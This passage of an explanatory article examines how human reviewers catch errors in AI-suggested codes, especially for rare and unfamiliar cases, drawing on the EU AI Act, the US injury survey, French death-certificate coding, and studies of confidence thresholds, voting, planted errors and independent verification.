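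A later clinician may also act on the code. In a documented parallel that did not involve AI, a patient's record listed cerebral palsy for four years after someone misread "CP", which shows that a wrong diagnosis can persist through repeated contact with a hospital. Beta-blockers are a common treatment after a heart attack but can narrow the airways, so a doctor who saw "reactive airway disease" in the heart-attack patient's record might hesitate to prescribe one, though there is no record of this happening.

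Finally, the code may become training data. Developers train models on codes from hospital records, errors included, as Yock and colleagues did with their classifier. It is less clear whether mistakes that reviewers missed in one model's output have made a later coding model worse, but the risk is greatest for rare codes. Fifteen wrong labels among 100 examples could teach a model the wrong pattern, while fifteen among 10,000 would hardly matter. If developers then tested the new model against the same records, they would count the repeated mistake as correct.

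### What the law asks of a reviewer

European law relies on human oversight to limit harms like these. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text of the AI Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do so must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
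- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- intervene or stop the system.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

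A system already in use by then comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. A tool that suggests billing codes may not count as high-risk, since that depends on its intended purpose.

Article 14 mostly covers what overseers must be able to do. It sets no minimum detection rate, either overall or for rare cases. Its most specific rule about checking applies to remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

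Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, given that in experiments, drivers whom researchers had warned about rare hazards still missed them, and physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned worse after wrong advice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise automation bias. Inspectors could easily end up checking for training certificates and an override button instead, because these are much simpler to verify. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, argue that meeting the Act's technical requirements is only a first level of conformity, and that full compliance also depends on how an organisation arranges the work.

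Reviewers may also lose skill while still formally doing the job. Gitau worries that pathologists who leave routine bone marrow samples to AI will gradually lose the practice they need to recognise its mistakes. This is an argument rather than a finding, but it applies especially to rare cells, which a pathologist needs many samples to learn.

Having a reviewer therefore doesn't by itself show that errors in small groups are under control. Two hospitals might use the same model and have a trained coder approve every code, but coders at the first notice 80% of the errors on rare diseases and coders at the second notice 40%. With the error rates from the coding office, 5% of rare cases would stay wrong in the first hospital and 15% in the second. Yet both could show an inspector the same training records and a signature on every note. To tell the hospitals apart, the inspector would need a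 sample of rare cases, chosen without relying on the recorded codes, and an independent judgement of the right answer for each.

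## Can confidence scores send the right cases to a person?

An office can also try to pick out doubtful cases for human review. Many models give each output a confidence score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be right. The office sets a threshold, accepts every output that scores above it without review, and sends the rest to a person. Reviewers then see fewer cases, although those cases tend to take longer than average.

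Nobody reviews the accepted outputs, so the detection rate d for them is zero. Any error that scores above the threshold stays in the records, however good the reviewers are.

### Right on average, wrong on the rare class

Scores are calibrated when they match observed accuracy. Of all the outputs that score 0.95, for example, 95% should be right. In general,

P(right | score = s) = s

Scores can meet this definition and still be far too high for a rare class. Suppose 1,000 suggestions each score 0.95, and 980 of them concern common diseases while 20 concern rare ones. If 941 of the common ones and 9 of the rare ones are right, the total is 950, which matches the score. But that is 96% of the common cases and only 45% of the rare ones. Rare cases are so few that one extra percentage point of accuracy on the common cases offsets a 50-point shortfall on the rare ones.

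One reason is that a model with few examples of a disease to learn from may estimate its probability poorly. But even perfect estimates don't solve the problem. Suppose that 97 of every 100 notes with a certain wording concern a common disease and the other three concern a rare one. A model that suggests the common code with a score of 0.97 is perfectly calibrated for that wording, yet it is wrong about all three patients with the rare disease. If only scores below 0.95 go to a person, none of those errors is reviewed. More training on such notes wouldn't help, because they lack the information that separates the two diseases, which a laboratory result might provide.

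### The US injury survey

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses confidence thresholds when coding workplace injuries. Its annual survey collects about 300,000 short descriptions of injuries, such as a nurse straining her back while catching a patient. Each description needs up to six codes, for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event, and the main and secondary sources of the injury. People assigned all the codes until the 2014 survey, when the Bureau began accepting a model's code if its confidence score passed a threshold.

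| Survey year | Codes assigned by machine |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% of occupation codes, none of the others |
| 2016 | 75% of occupation codes, 14% to 70% of the other main types |
| 2018 (estimate) | 60% to 98%, depending on the type of code |
| 2019 | About 85% of all codes |
| 2021–22 | About 92% of all codes |

The last figure comes from a page that the Bureau updated in January 2024, so the share may have changed since then.

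The Bureau compared the machine with people before it expanded automatic coding. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Alexander Measure, 2017) describes the test, which used 1,000 random cases from 2011. Three experts in different regions recoded each case without seeing the original codes or talking to one another, and experts in the national office settled any disagreements. The "people" in the table are the coders who first handled these cases in 2011, and their scores benefit from automated checks and later reviews. The Macro-F1 columns average the scores (out of 100) for each code, so a code that appears once counts as much as one that appears a hundred times.

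| Type of code | Accuracy, people | Accuracy, neural network | Macro-F1, people | Macro-F1, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 78.6% | 46.4 | 56.0 |
| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 91.1% | 38.2 | 54.0 |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 91.9% | 62.0 | 73.4 |
| Event | 52.4% | 69.8% | 32.2 | 44.4 |
| Main source | 62.8% | 75.8% | 40.7 | 52.4 |

Both people and the network score much lower when every code counts equally, which suggests that both do worse on uncommon codes. Part of the drop may come from the small sample, because a code that appears only once gets a score of zero if the coder misses it. But these results give no evidence that people do better than the network on uncommon codes.

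In *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, Measure explains how the Bureau chooses the threshold. For each possible value from 0% to 100%, the Bureau takes the machine's code if its score is above that value and the human code otherwise. It then compares the mixture with the experts' answers and keeps the threshold that gives the best overall quality.

The best threshold therefore depends on how accurate the people are. They got about 68% of occupation codes right. If they were equally accurate on every case and the scores were calibrated, the best threshold for occupation codes would be about 0.68. The office would then accept a code with a one in four chance of being wrong, because a person would have about a one in three chance of getting it wrong. If people do worse on low-scoring cases, which seems likely, the best threshold would be lower.

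Like any random audit, the test also has too few cases of rare codes, since a sample of 1,000 contains few or no examples of any one of them. A threshold that gives the best overall quality could be far too low for such a code, and the test wouldn't show it.

Measure claims in the slides that the machine's predicted probabilities roughly match the true ones, and asks of the low-scoring cases, "Maybe a human knows?" Sometimes no human does, and in the 2017 test, pairs of regional experts agreed on average only 70.4% of the time. Measure gives the example of a worker whose job title is "firefighter/paramedic", although the classification has separate codes for firefighters and paramedics. A low score may correctly flag this case as doubtful, but a coder who sees only the job title can do little more than guess.

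A person can help by finding out more. In *Note to Reviewer*, a plan for an experiment on suggested codes, Kaplan (2021) says that coders often have to call employers back for missing details. Someone who phones the fire station can learn what the worker mostly does. Sending the case to a person helps much less if she has no time to call.

### A new word in 2020

In the 2020 survey, the Bureau sent every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" to people, because these cases were new and numerous. The share of codes assigned by machine fell that year. The Bureau later added covid cases to the training data and returned them to the machine, which assigned about 92% of all codes in 2021–22.

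The rule sensibly ignored the confidence scores. A model trained on earlier years had never processed the word "covid" in an injury report and could choose only among the codes it had learned. It might still have given a high score to a wrong code if the rest of the description resembled older cases, such as a nurse's exposure to an infectious patient. The Bureau did not publish the scores for these cases, so we don't know how many the ordinary threshold would have sent to a person.

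Covid was also an unusually easy new term to handle. Everyone at the Bureau knew the word, two search terms could find most cases, and there were quickly enough cases to retrain the model. Even so, the rule would have missed a description that said only "tested positive after caring for patient".

A new term that stays rare would be much harder to catch. Suppose a new industrial chemical injures 30 workers in a year. Nobody would know to search for its name, and the model might never get enough examples to learn it. Measure recommends holding back a sample of cases and continually reassessing the model, but a random sample of 1,000 descriptions would probably include none of the 30.

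The decision shows that people can take over when a model has no examples to learn from. But the Bureau doesn't report how accurately they coded the covid cases. Any mistake they made consistently could also have entered the training data and taught the model to repeat it.

An office also needs enough trained people to take over. Measure warned in 2017 that new classification systems might force the Bureau back to manual coding until it had enough examples. The Bureau planned to adopt a new system for injury codes starting with the 2023 survey. An office that had let most of its coders go would struggle to return to manual coding, and the remaining coders would have had less practice on ordinary cases.

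### What gets past the threshold

Rare cases can fare badly even when a threshold works well overall. Suppose an office has 9,800 common cases and 200 rare ones.

| | Cases | Pass the threshold | Wrong among those that pass | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,800 | 8,820 (90%) | 88 (1%) | 980 |
| Rare | 200 | 120 (60%) | 24 (20%) | 80 |
| All | 10,000 | 8,940 | 112 (1.3%) | 1,060 |

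Rare cases make up 1.3% of the cases that pass without review, but 21% of the errors among them. The threshold sends 40% of rare cases to a person, compared with 10% of common ones. This raises rare cases from 2% of all cases to 7.5% of those the reviewers see, which should make them a little harder to overlook. But even if the reviewers made no mistakes, 12% of all rare cases would end up wrong, compared with 0.9% of common ones.

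If the office could identify every rare case, it could send them all to a person, adding only 120 cases to the 1,060 that people already check. But the model is right on 80% of those 120, so the change would help only if people did better than that. At the 68% accuracy that people achieved on occupation codes, errors in these cases would rise from 24 to about 38.

A stricter threshold might not help the rare group much either. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested models that give no answer when their confidence is low. It used five sets of images and text in which models were known to rely on misleading clues. In the chest X-rays, for instance, models used tubes and other devices as a sign of fluid around the lung, much as the collapsed-lung model relied on chest drains. The study compared accuracy across groups such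 as patients with fluid but no device.

Average accuracy rose in all five sets as the models answered fewer cases, but the group with the lowest accuracy often gained much less or lost accuracy. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the researchers raised the threshold until the model answered only half the cases. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 percentage points to 20. In a task about hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell because the model was wrong about that group more often when its confidence was high.

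Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin m, which is the model's confidence in an answer, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. (Confidence here starts at zero and has no upper limit.) With a threshold t, the accuracy of the answers that pass is

P(m ≥ t) / [P(m ≥ t) + P(m ≤ −t)]

They prove that if the margins follow a bell curve, a stricter threshold improves accuracy for a group that starts above 50% and lowers it for one that starts below. For example, in a group whose margins average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 lifts accuracy from 84% to 96%. In a second group with the same standard deviation but an average of −0.25, the same change lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%. Most of the second group's confident answers are wrong, so the stricter threshold removes a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong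 ones.

The gaps mostly disappeared when the researchers trained models to do well on whichever group had the worst results. Stricter thresholds then helped every group. But this training requires someone to label the groups in advance, which an office can't do for a disease nobody has thought to look for.

The experiments did not vary rarity by itself, and the researchers chose data on which models were already known to fail some groups. No person reviewed the cases the model left unanswered. If a reviewer handled those well, groups with many unanswered cases might fare better than the model's accuracy on their answered cases suggests.

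### When models disagree

An office can also run several models, or the same model several times, and send a case to a person when the answers differ. *RDMA* (Wu, Sun and Cross, 2025) used this approach to correct an older set of labels for rare diseases in hospital notes. The RDMA system searches each note for rare diseases and compares its findings with the older labels. A language model then rechecks each finding, and the system flags a case for a person when this check conflicts with the comparison, such as when a disease appears in both sets of labels but fails the check.

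One of the errors in the older labels was to treat the abbreviation "NPH" as normal pressure hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. In the note that Wu and colleagues show, it meant neutral protamine Hagedorn, a type of insulin. RDMA flagged the label, and human experts confirmed the mistake.

The system reduced the number of labels that a person had to review again from 333 to 122. Wu and colleagues also report how well the labels agreed with a human annotator, using Cohen's kappa, which is

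κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. According to the paper's appendix, kappa was 0.454 for the older labels and 0.810 for those produced with RDMA's help.

These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy. The same doctoral student reviewed all the labels for the comparison and later reviewed the flagged cases for the assisted version, so the two sets should agree fairly well even where the student was wrong. The paper is also inconsistent about the lower figure, since one of its tables gives almost the same number for RDMA alone.

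Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that every run makes. If the older labels, RDMA's search and the final check all misread an abbreviation in the same way, the system won't flag it. The final check also missed context in one note, where it recognised "HIT" as heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, a reaction to a blood thinner, but overlooked that the test for it was negative.

Models from different companies may be less likely to share mistakes. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had six language models from six companies label what tutors said in mathematics lessons, choosing from 30 kinds of teaching move. In earlier tests, models from different companies gave more varied answers than models from the same company, while asking a model to imitate individual experts made little difference. The researchers measured disagreement among the six models on a scale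 from 0, when all chose the same label, to 1, when all chose different ones. An even split between two labels scores about 0.39.

The models tended to disagree more on the harder cases. For the ten labels with the most disagreement, their combined answers had an F1 score of 0.295 against the experts' labels, compared with 0.660 for the ten with the least. Even 0.660 is far from perfect, so agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right.

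He and colleagues used the disagreements to choose cases for experts to explain, so that they could improve the written instructions for the models. They didn't test whether sending such cases to a person as they arrived would reduce errors. The results also come from one project with two experts, and a teaching move can be hard to label without being rare.

### Death certificates in France

France has combined confidence scores, disagreement and fixed rules on a national scale. Its statisticians code the cause of each death from what a doctor wrote on the certificate. For deaths in 2018 and 2019, a rule-based program coded 62% of certificates, and there weren't enough staff to code the rest by hand. Zambetta, Razakamanana and colleagues (2023) report in *Combining a deep-learning-based approach, rule-based automated expert system and targeted manual coding* that neural networks coded 34%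 and people coded 3%.

The statisticians used several criteria to choose that 3%. Regardless of the networks' confidence, they sent people the certificates that mentioned HIV and most of the maternal and child deaths that the program couldn't code. People also coded a large research sample. For the rest, the statisticians estimated the networks' accuracy in each broad category used in European statistics. Where the estimate was below 90%, people coded the certificates with the lowest confidence scores until the category's expected accuracy reached 90%. For viral hepatitis, this meant coding 101 certificates across the two years. Where there was time, people continued towards 92.5%.

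A target like this protects a small category better than an overall average does, but it can miss homicides recorded under another cause, as can an audit that sorts cases by their recorded codes. The statisticians therefore had a person code any certificate that mentioned homicide, or for which any of the models had proposed it, if the final choice was a different cause. This added about 250 certificates a year to the manual workload. Similar rules for tuberculosis and drug dependence added far fewer.

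Low confidence scores did flag many of the errors. Zambetta and colleagues estimate that coding a low-scoring certificate by hand improved accuracy 2.4 times as much as coding a random one. Since the networks were wrong on about 18% of the certificates that people would otherwise have coded, this implies that they were wrong on roughly 43% of the low-scoring ones. The estimate assumes that people always choose the right code, which is optimistic if French coders are no more accurate than those in the US injury survey.

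The final codes would match those from traditional coding for an estimated 93.4% of certificates, and for 84.1% of the certificates that the rule-based program couldn't code. Accuracy was much lower in some small categories. The method undercounted accidental poisonings by about 8% and "other external causes" by 37%, although a new certificate form may explain part of the larger gap. Zambetta and colleagues advise against interpreting trends in "other external causes" and recommend merging it with larger categories. CépiDc (2025), the centre that produces the statistics, used the same three methods for deaths in 2022.

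## Which changes help reviewers catch errors on rare and unfamiliar cases?

Sending a doubtful case to a person helps only if they catch the error. The best-tested ways to make that more likely change how often people see a rare target, but almost none of those tests showed people a model's suggestion. Researchers have tested remedies for unfamiliar terms much less.

### Why a vote doesn't rescue a rare case

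An office could ask several people to judge each case and take the majority view. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, using data from an earlier experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into blasts and other cells. Before each block, the students learned what share of its images would be blasts.

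When 10% of the images showed blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of them. For each image, the researchers drew seven students' answers at random and took the majority verdict. The majority missed fewer blasts than individuals did at every other prevalence tested, from 25% to 90%, but at 10% it did no better and apparently missed slightly more.

The arithmetic of voting explains why. If each of three people is right with probability p, and they judge independently, the majority is right with probability

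p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term covers the case where all three are right, and the second covers exactly two. If p is 0.7, a majority of three voters is right 78% of the time and a majority of seven 87%. If p is 0.3, those figures fall to 22% and 13%. A majority is therefore more accurate than one voter when p is above one half and less accurate when it is below. The students were right about 48.9% of the blasts, so adding votes could only lower accuracy.

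Real images also differ in difficulty, and reviewers vote on each one separately. Voting therefore helps with the blasts that most people recognise but makes the group more likely to miss the rest. An office would have the same problem with "NIPD" if two coders took it for a prenatal test and outvoted a third who had worked on a dialysis unit.

The students got no feedback during these blocks, yet they still missed more blasts when blasts were rare. Knowing the prevalence was evidently enough.

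### Feedback with more rare cases in it

For their second study, Epping and colleagues used DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images were gold-standard items, which had known answers, and players received feedback on them. The researchers collected labels from the other two thirds, on which players received no feedback. Blasts always made up 20% of these unlabelled images, but either 20% or 50% of the gold-standard items. The researchers also varied whether players answered yes or no or used a slider to rate the likelihood of a blast. Each of the 290 players worked under only one of the four combinations.

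With balanced feedback, players missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, whichever way they answered. Blasts were equally rare in every group among the images used for the comparison, so the players' behaviour really did change. But the balanced gold-standard items also raised the share of blasts among all the images players saw from 20% to 30%, so the result could come from the feedback or from seeing more blasts.

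The extra false alarms from balanced feedback can outnumber the misses it prevents. When 20% of cells are blasts, other cells outnumber them four to one, so a rise of one percentage point in the false alarm rate adds as many errors as a four-point fall in the miss rate removes. When only 1% are blasts, the miss rate would have to fall by 99 points to offset the same rise. Balanced feedback makes sense for rare targets only where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

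Epping and colleagues also corrected the likelihoods after people had given them. If someone gave a likelihood p, the corrected value f comes from

ln[f/(1 − f)] = α · ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

where β moves all the answers up or down and α spreads them out or pulls them together. The researchers chose α and β so that the corrected answers fitted the gold-standard items as well as possible. For example, if α is 1 and β is 1.1, an answer of 30% becomes 56%, which turns a "probably not" into a "probably".

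They applied this correction to each person's answers, and then to the average of nine people's answers. The table shows the share of blasts missed when 20% of the gold-standard items were blasts.

| Answers | Missed by individuals | Missed by crowds of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 35–40% | 28% |
| Likelihoods, uncorrected | 35–40% | Well below 28% |
| Likelihoods, corrected for each person | 58% | About 55% |
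| Likelihoods, corrected for each person and then for the crowd | – | About 9% |

Correcting individuals' judgments led to many more misses. Epping and colleagues suggest that each person sees too few gold-standard items for a stable correction, and that the correction can go too far when targets are rare. But even a perfect correction could increase misses. If only one cell in five is a blast and the evidence about a particular cell is weak, a well-calibrated estimate will often be under 50%, which counts as a "no". Individuals' false alarm rates fell from 10–15% to about 3%, as one would expect if people had become stricter.

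An average of such cautious answers is too cautious. Suppose three people independently put the chance of a blast at 40%, when the prevalence is 20%. Each has found some evidence for a blast, and their combined evidence makes the chance about 83%, but the average is still 40%. In one set of crowd answers in the study, about 75% of the images that scored between 29% and 43% were blasts. The second correction moved such scores above 50%, though it also raised the crowd's false alarms, but only to about 3%.

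In 1,000 cells with 200 blasts, a crowd that answered yes or no would miss 56 of the blasts. With both corrections, it would miss 18 and raise about 24 false alarms. If those rates held when only 10 of the 1,000 cells were blasts, the crowd would find nine of them and raise about 30 false alarms.

The researchers also trained image-recognition models on these labels. Models trained on the yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts, slightly less than the 28% that the labels themselves missed. Models trained on the fully corrected labels missed the fewest when blasts were rare in the feedback. But every model's likelihoods matched reality less well than the labels it learned from, so an office that wanted to apply a confidence threshold to these scores would have to correct them again.

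The 9% result is of limited use to a coding office, where one reviewer usually checks each note, because it depends on nine people per image and the correction did harm when applied to one person at a time. Nobody in the study saw an AI suggestion, either. Epping and colleagues also recommend using two sets of gold-standard items, an idea that transfers more easily. One set has rare cases at their real prevalence, to measure how well people do, and the other has more rare cases, to give them feedback.

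### Bursts of targets and planted threats

The idea of showing people extra targets is older. In 2007, Wolfe and co-workers tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including pairs of searchers and forced delays. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people detect more rare targets. These bursts also raised false alarms.

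Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) later studied the problem in professionals in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners searched five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs. Threats were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. Screeners detected threats better in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Caruso and colleagues attribute this to a more lenient criterion for reporting a threat, which persisted after threats became rare again. One further set of bags is too little to show how long the effect would last in a working week, and practice may also have helped by then.

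Becker and colleagues compared showing extra targets in a burst with scattering them through the work. Their 102 students searched 250 displays for a T, which appeared in 10% of them, and also saw 50 extra displays with feedback. Detection improved by a similar amount either way, and false alarms stayed very rare. The extra displays made the session one fifth longer.

However, when people searched for both a T and an O but all the extra targets were one letter, they got no better at finding the other. In a later experiment, 80% of the extra targets were one letter and 20% the other. Detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the more common letter and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other, though the smaller rise could be chance. Feedback made little clear difference to the size of the gain, which suggests that much of the gain came from seeing targets more often.

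A coder who keeps meeting planted errors about dialysis may therefore get better at spotting wrong dialysis codes but still miss an invented physical examination. The office would have to plant many kinds of error, and it can't plant one that nobody has thought of. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* instead trained novices to recognise 14 categories of harmless item, and they could then search simulated baggage effectively for whatever didn't fit. A coder who knows the common codes very well might likewise notice an odd one, but the training used pictures of luggage, and a text has no comparable set of harmless objects.

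Some airports already use threat image projection, software that plants a picture of a weapon in the X-ray of a passenger's bag and immediately tells the screener if she finds it. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that hadn't. The airports may have differed in other ways, and the United States keeps the performance data secret, so outsiders can't easily check how much of the gain comes from the planted images.

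Planted items also have to be convincing. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some of the images look artificial. Screeners could then learn to detect the fakes. A planted coding error that no model would make, such as a fracture code on a note about asthma, would also look artificial.

Using planted errors to judge individual reviewers needs even more care. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling enough data and using a large library that represents the real threats. Few offices could collect even 40 planted errors for one rare diagnosis, and 40 would still give an imprecise estimate. A reviewer who catches 32 of them has a detection rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 90%.

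Planted errors might help a coder catch more real ones, according to a rough calculation. Suppose she has a sensitivity of d′ = 2, wants only to be right as often as possible, and checks 600 suggestions a day, of which 12 are wrong. She would catch about two of the errors. If the office added 53 suggestions it knew to be wrong, errors would make up 10% of her work, and she would catch five or six of the 12 real ones if she adjusted fully to the higher rate. She would also object to about ten correct suggestions instead of one. At half a minute per item, checking the planted errors would take her nearly half an hour, and the office would have to keep them out of patients' records.

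It isn't clear that inserting catch trials works better than adding a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that catch trials did not improve sensitivity over double screening. The evidence on second readers is also mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it didn't.

Most other remedies have helped little. An eye tracker that showed people which parts of a display they hadn't yet looked at did not make them search more thoroughly. Video recording improved detection in general, but the gap between rare and common targets remained. Asking people which object most resembled the target removed that gap, but it returned when they had to say whether that object was a target. An undo key, which Fleck and Mitroff gave their searchers, is easy to add and worth having, but people can use it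 to correct only the errors they notice themselves.

Motivation may help more. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduced the effect, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports a similar benefit from intrinsic motivation and false feedback. False feedback can involve telling people they missed targets that weren't there. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram task in which exaggerating people's misses made them report too many cancers. This method also requires an employer to lie to its staff.

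### Checking a decision or making it again

In dependent verification, a coder sees a suggested code and decides whether it is right. In independent verification, someone codes the note without seeing the first answer, and the office compares the two. The distinction comes from survey research, where people have long checked each other's coding of written answers.

Beck and colleagues draw on Lyberg and co-workers' 2012 work on survey coding to explain why dependent checks go wrong. People try to save mental effort, use rules of thumb, and are influenced by how much they like or trust the source. They also expect a suggestion to have some logic behind it. Beck and colleagues derived no hypothesis from this last tendency because they couldn't observe it directly, but it may well matter for unfamiliar terms. A coder who sees a prenatal code beside "ESKD on NIPD" could assume there is a good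 reason for the code that she doesn't know.

A made-up example shows what independent coding can add. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 notes wrong.

| | Dependent check | Independent coding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions exposed, of 100 | 60 | 95 |
| Right suggestions questioned, of 900 | 18 | 135 |
| Cases for someone to settle | 78 | 230 |

Here the independent coder codes 85% of the notes correctly and makes the same mistake as the model on five. On another 10 notes, both are wrong but give different answers, so the disagreement still exposes the model's error. But someone has to settle 230 conflicts, and if that person handles them badly, the overcorrection rate rises.

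Independent coding has less of an advantage when notes contain unfamiliar terms. It keeps the model's suggestion from influencing the coder, but the coder may still make the same mistakes as the model. If both misread the same abbreviations and agree on 40 of the 100 notes the model got wrong, independent coding exposes only 60 of the errors, no more than having the coder check the model's suggestions.

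The mammography study by Taib and colleagues comes closest to a real comparison. Readers found far more of the cancers the software had missed when they worked without it than when its marks were on the screen. An office that collected readings made without the software and then compared them with its output could have exposed many more of the cancers it missed, though a clinic would see far fewer such cases than this set of images contained.

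Adding a second reviewer who sees the same model suggestion usually helps less than adding an independent one. Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of a model's wrong suggestions. If their misses were unrelated, only 16% of the wrong suggestions would get past both. But some wrong suggestions look more plausible than others. If each reviewer misses 76% of the more plausible half and 4% of the more obvious half, then 29% will get past both. This can happen even if the reviewers never talk to each other, because the same suggestion has influenced both.

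Agreement among reviewers is also a poor sign of quality. Beck and colleagues point out that studies may overestimate the quality of AI-assisted labels when they measure it by how often people agree. They cite earlier work in which errors were more systematic when people started from suggested labels than when they worked from scratch. A second reviewer is less likely to expose a systematic error than a random one, because both people may make the same mistake.

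A compromise that needs only one reviewer is to have her record her own answer before the AI's suggestion appears. This is meant to help her catch errors, since she has to work through the case before she can defer to the model. It has helped people who search mammograms for cancers. But in a study by Rainey and colleagues, student radiographers also answered first, and they still gave up correct answers and became less accurate when the AI was wrong.

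The record of the reviewer's first answer may be the more useful part. If that answer differs from the model's suggestion, the software could send both to a colleague without saying which came from the model, instead of leaving the reviewer to talk herself out of her own answer. Having reviewers answer first would use up much of the time the model was supposed to save, since the Seoul coders took about twice as long per note when they worked alone. An office could limit the extra time by using the method on a sample of notes, or on the kinds of note where it suspects that errors get through. None of these studies tested the method on terms that reviewers didn't know.

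### Help with a term the reviewer doesn't know

A reviewer who doesn't understand the term won't learn which code to choose by looking again. Definitions and alternative candidates are mainly meant to improve the repair rate r, although a definition can also help her see that a plausible suggestion is wrong.

There is fairly good evidence that looking things up helps. In the abbreviation study by Rajkomar and colleagues, laypeople did much better when they could use Google, although they were working out the meanings themselves rather than checking a model's answers.

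Definitions should come from a source other than the model that made the suggestion, because a model that has misread "NIPD" will define it to match the misreading. A glossary compiled by the department would show the conflict. However, it takes work to maintain, and coders have to open it, which they are less likely to do if correcting a suggestion already takes extra effort.

A list of candidate concepts makes errors easier to correct when it includes the right one, but the Seoul coders still passed over many correct concepts. A note beside each candidate might help by stating how it differs from similar concepts, such as whether fluid stays in the abdomen during the day. The Seoul study did not test this. The closest evidence is an exploratory analysis by Recchia and colleagues, in which participants judged a model's wrong answers correctly more often after reading arguments for both options.

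A specialist can help both catch errors and correct them. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones did, and oncologists knew more of one set of acronyms than paediatricians did. Sending cases of a rare disease to the clinic that treats it also gives them to reviewers who see the disease more often. A metabolic specialist may see a disease every week that a general coder sees twice a year, so she should be less likely to overlook it.

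Specialists are expensive, but they may have little work to do. If 30 of 600 items a day contain an unfamiliar term and a specialist needs two minutes for each, they take her an hour. The coder, at six minutes each, would have needed three hours. There is reason not to treat the specialist's answer as final, since the oncology specialists found fewer than half of the planted errors in discharge summaries. It would also be sensible to hide the model's suggestion until she has given her own answer, since even the very experienced radiologists accepted many wrong suggestions.

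The bigger difficulty is recognising that a term is unfamiliar. The person who read "CP" as cerebral palsy presumably thought they knew what it meant, so they had no reason to ask anyone. Fixed rules could catch some of these cases, for example by sending every abbreviation with more than one recorded meaning to the department that wrote the note.

Letting reviewers answer "I do not know" is meant to prevent a different error, in which a reviewer confidently makes a wrong correction. A coder who must choose something may replace a wrong code with another wrong one, or change a correct code because the term is unfamiliar. Participants in Rajkomar and colleagues' study had a similar option. Laypeople without Google skipped most of the abbreviations, but about 18% of their attempts were still wrong. The option prevented many guesses, but not the mistakes of people who felt sure.

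The slider that Epping and colleagues tested is a finer version of the same option, and it helped with rare targets. Someone who puts the chance of a blast at 40% gives an office more information than someone who clicks "no", and crowds missed far fewer blasts when people could express such doubts. With a single reviewer, an office could at least use a 40% rating to move the case up the queue for a second opinion.

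Both methods need somebody to receive the doubtful cases. If nobody does, the unanswered notes pile up, and a manager may press the coders to guess. The button can also become the easiest way to get through a hard batch. An office could discourage this by asking coders for a few words about what is unclear, but if that takes longer than accepting the suggestion, they will again be tempted to accept it.

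### Breaks and rotation

None of this helps much if the reviewer has stopped paying attention. EU rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over that period. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, cites a study of planted threats in which the detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. It fell by only 2% at first, then more steeply. Breaks can restore performance in such tasks.

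Those planted threats were rare targets, so the result is relevant to detection. But a screener has seconds for each bag and can't set the pace as freely as a coder can, so applying the 20-minute limit to an office would be rash. Alternating between checking suggestions and coding from scratch seems a reasonable way to break up the work, and would keep coders in practice for days when the model fails. Rotating coders between departments might relieve boredom, but it is riskier because a coder who moves from the dialysis unit to the eye hospital every week will meet more abbreviations she doesn't know.
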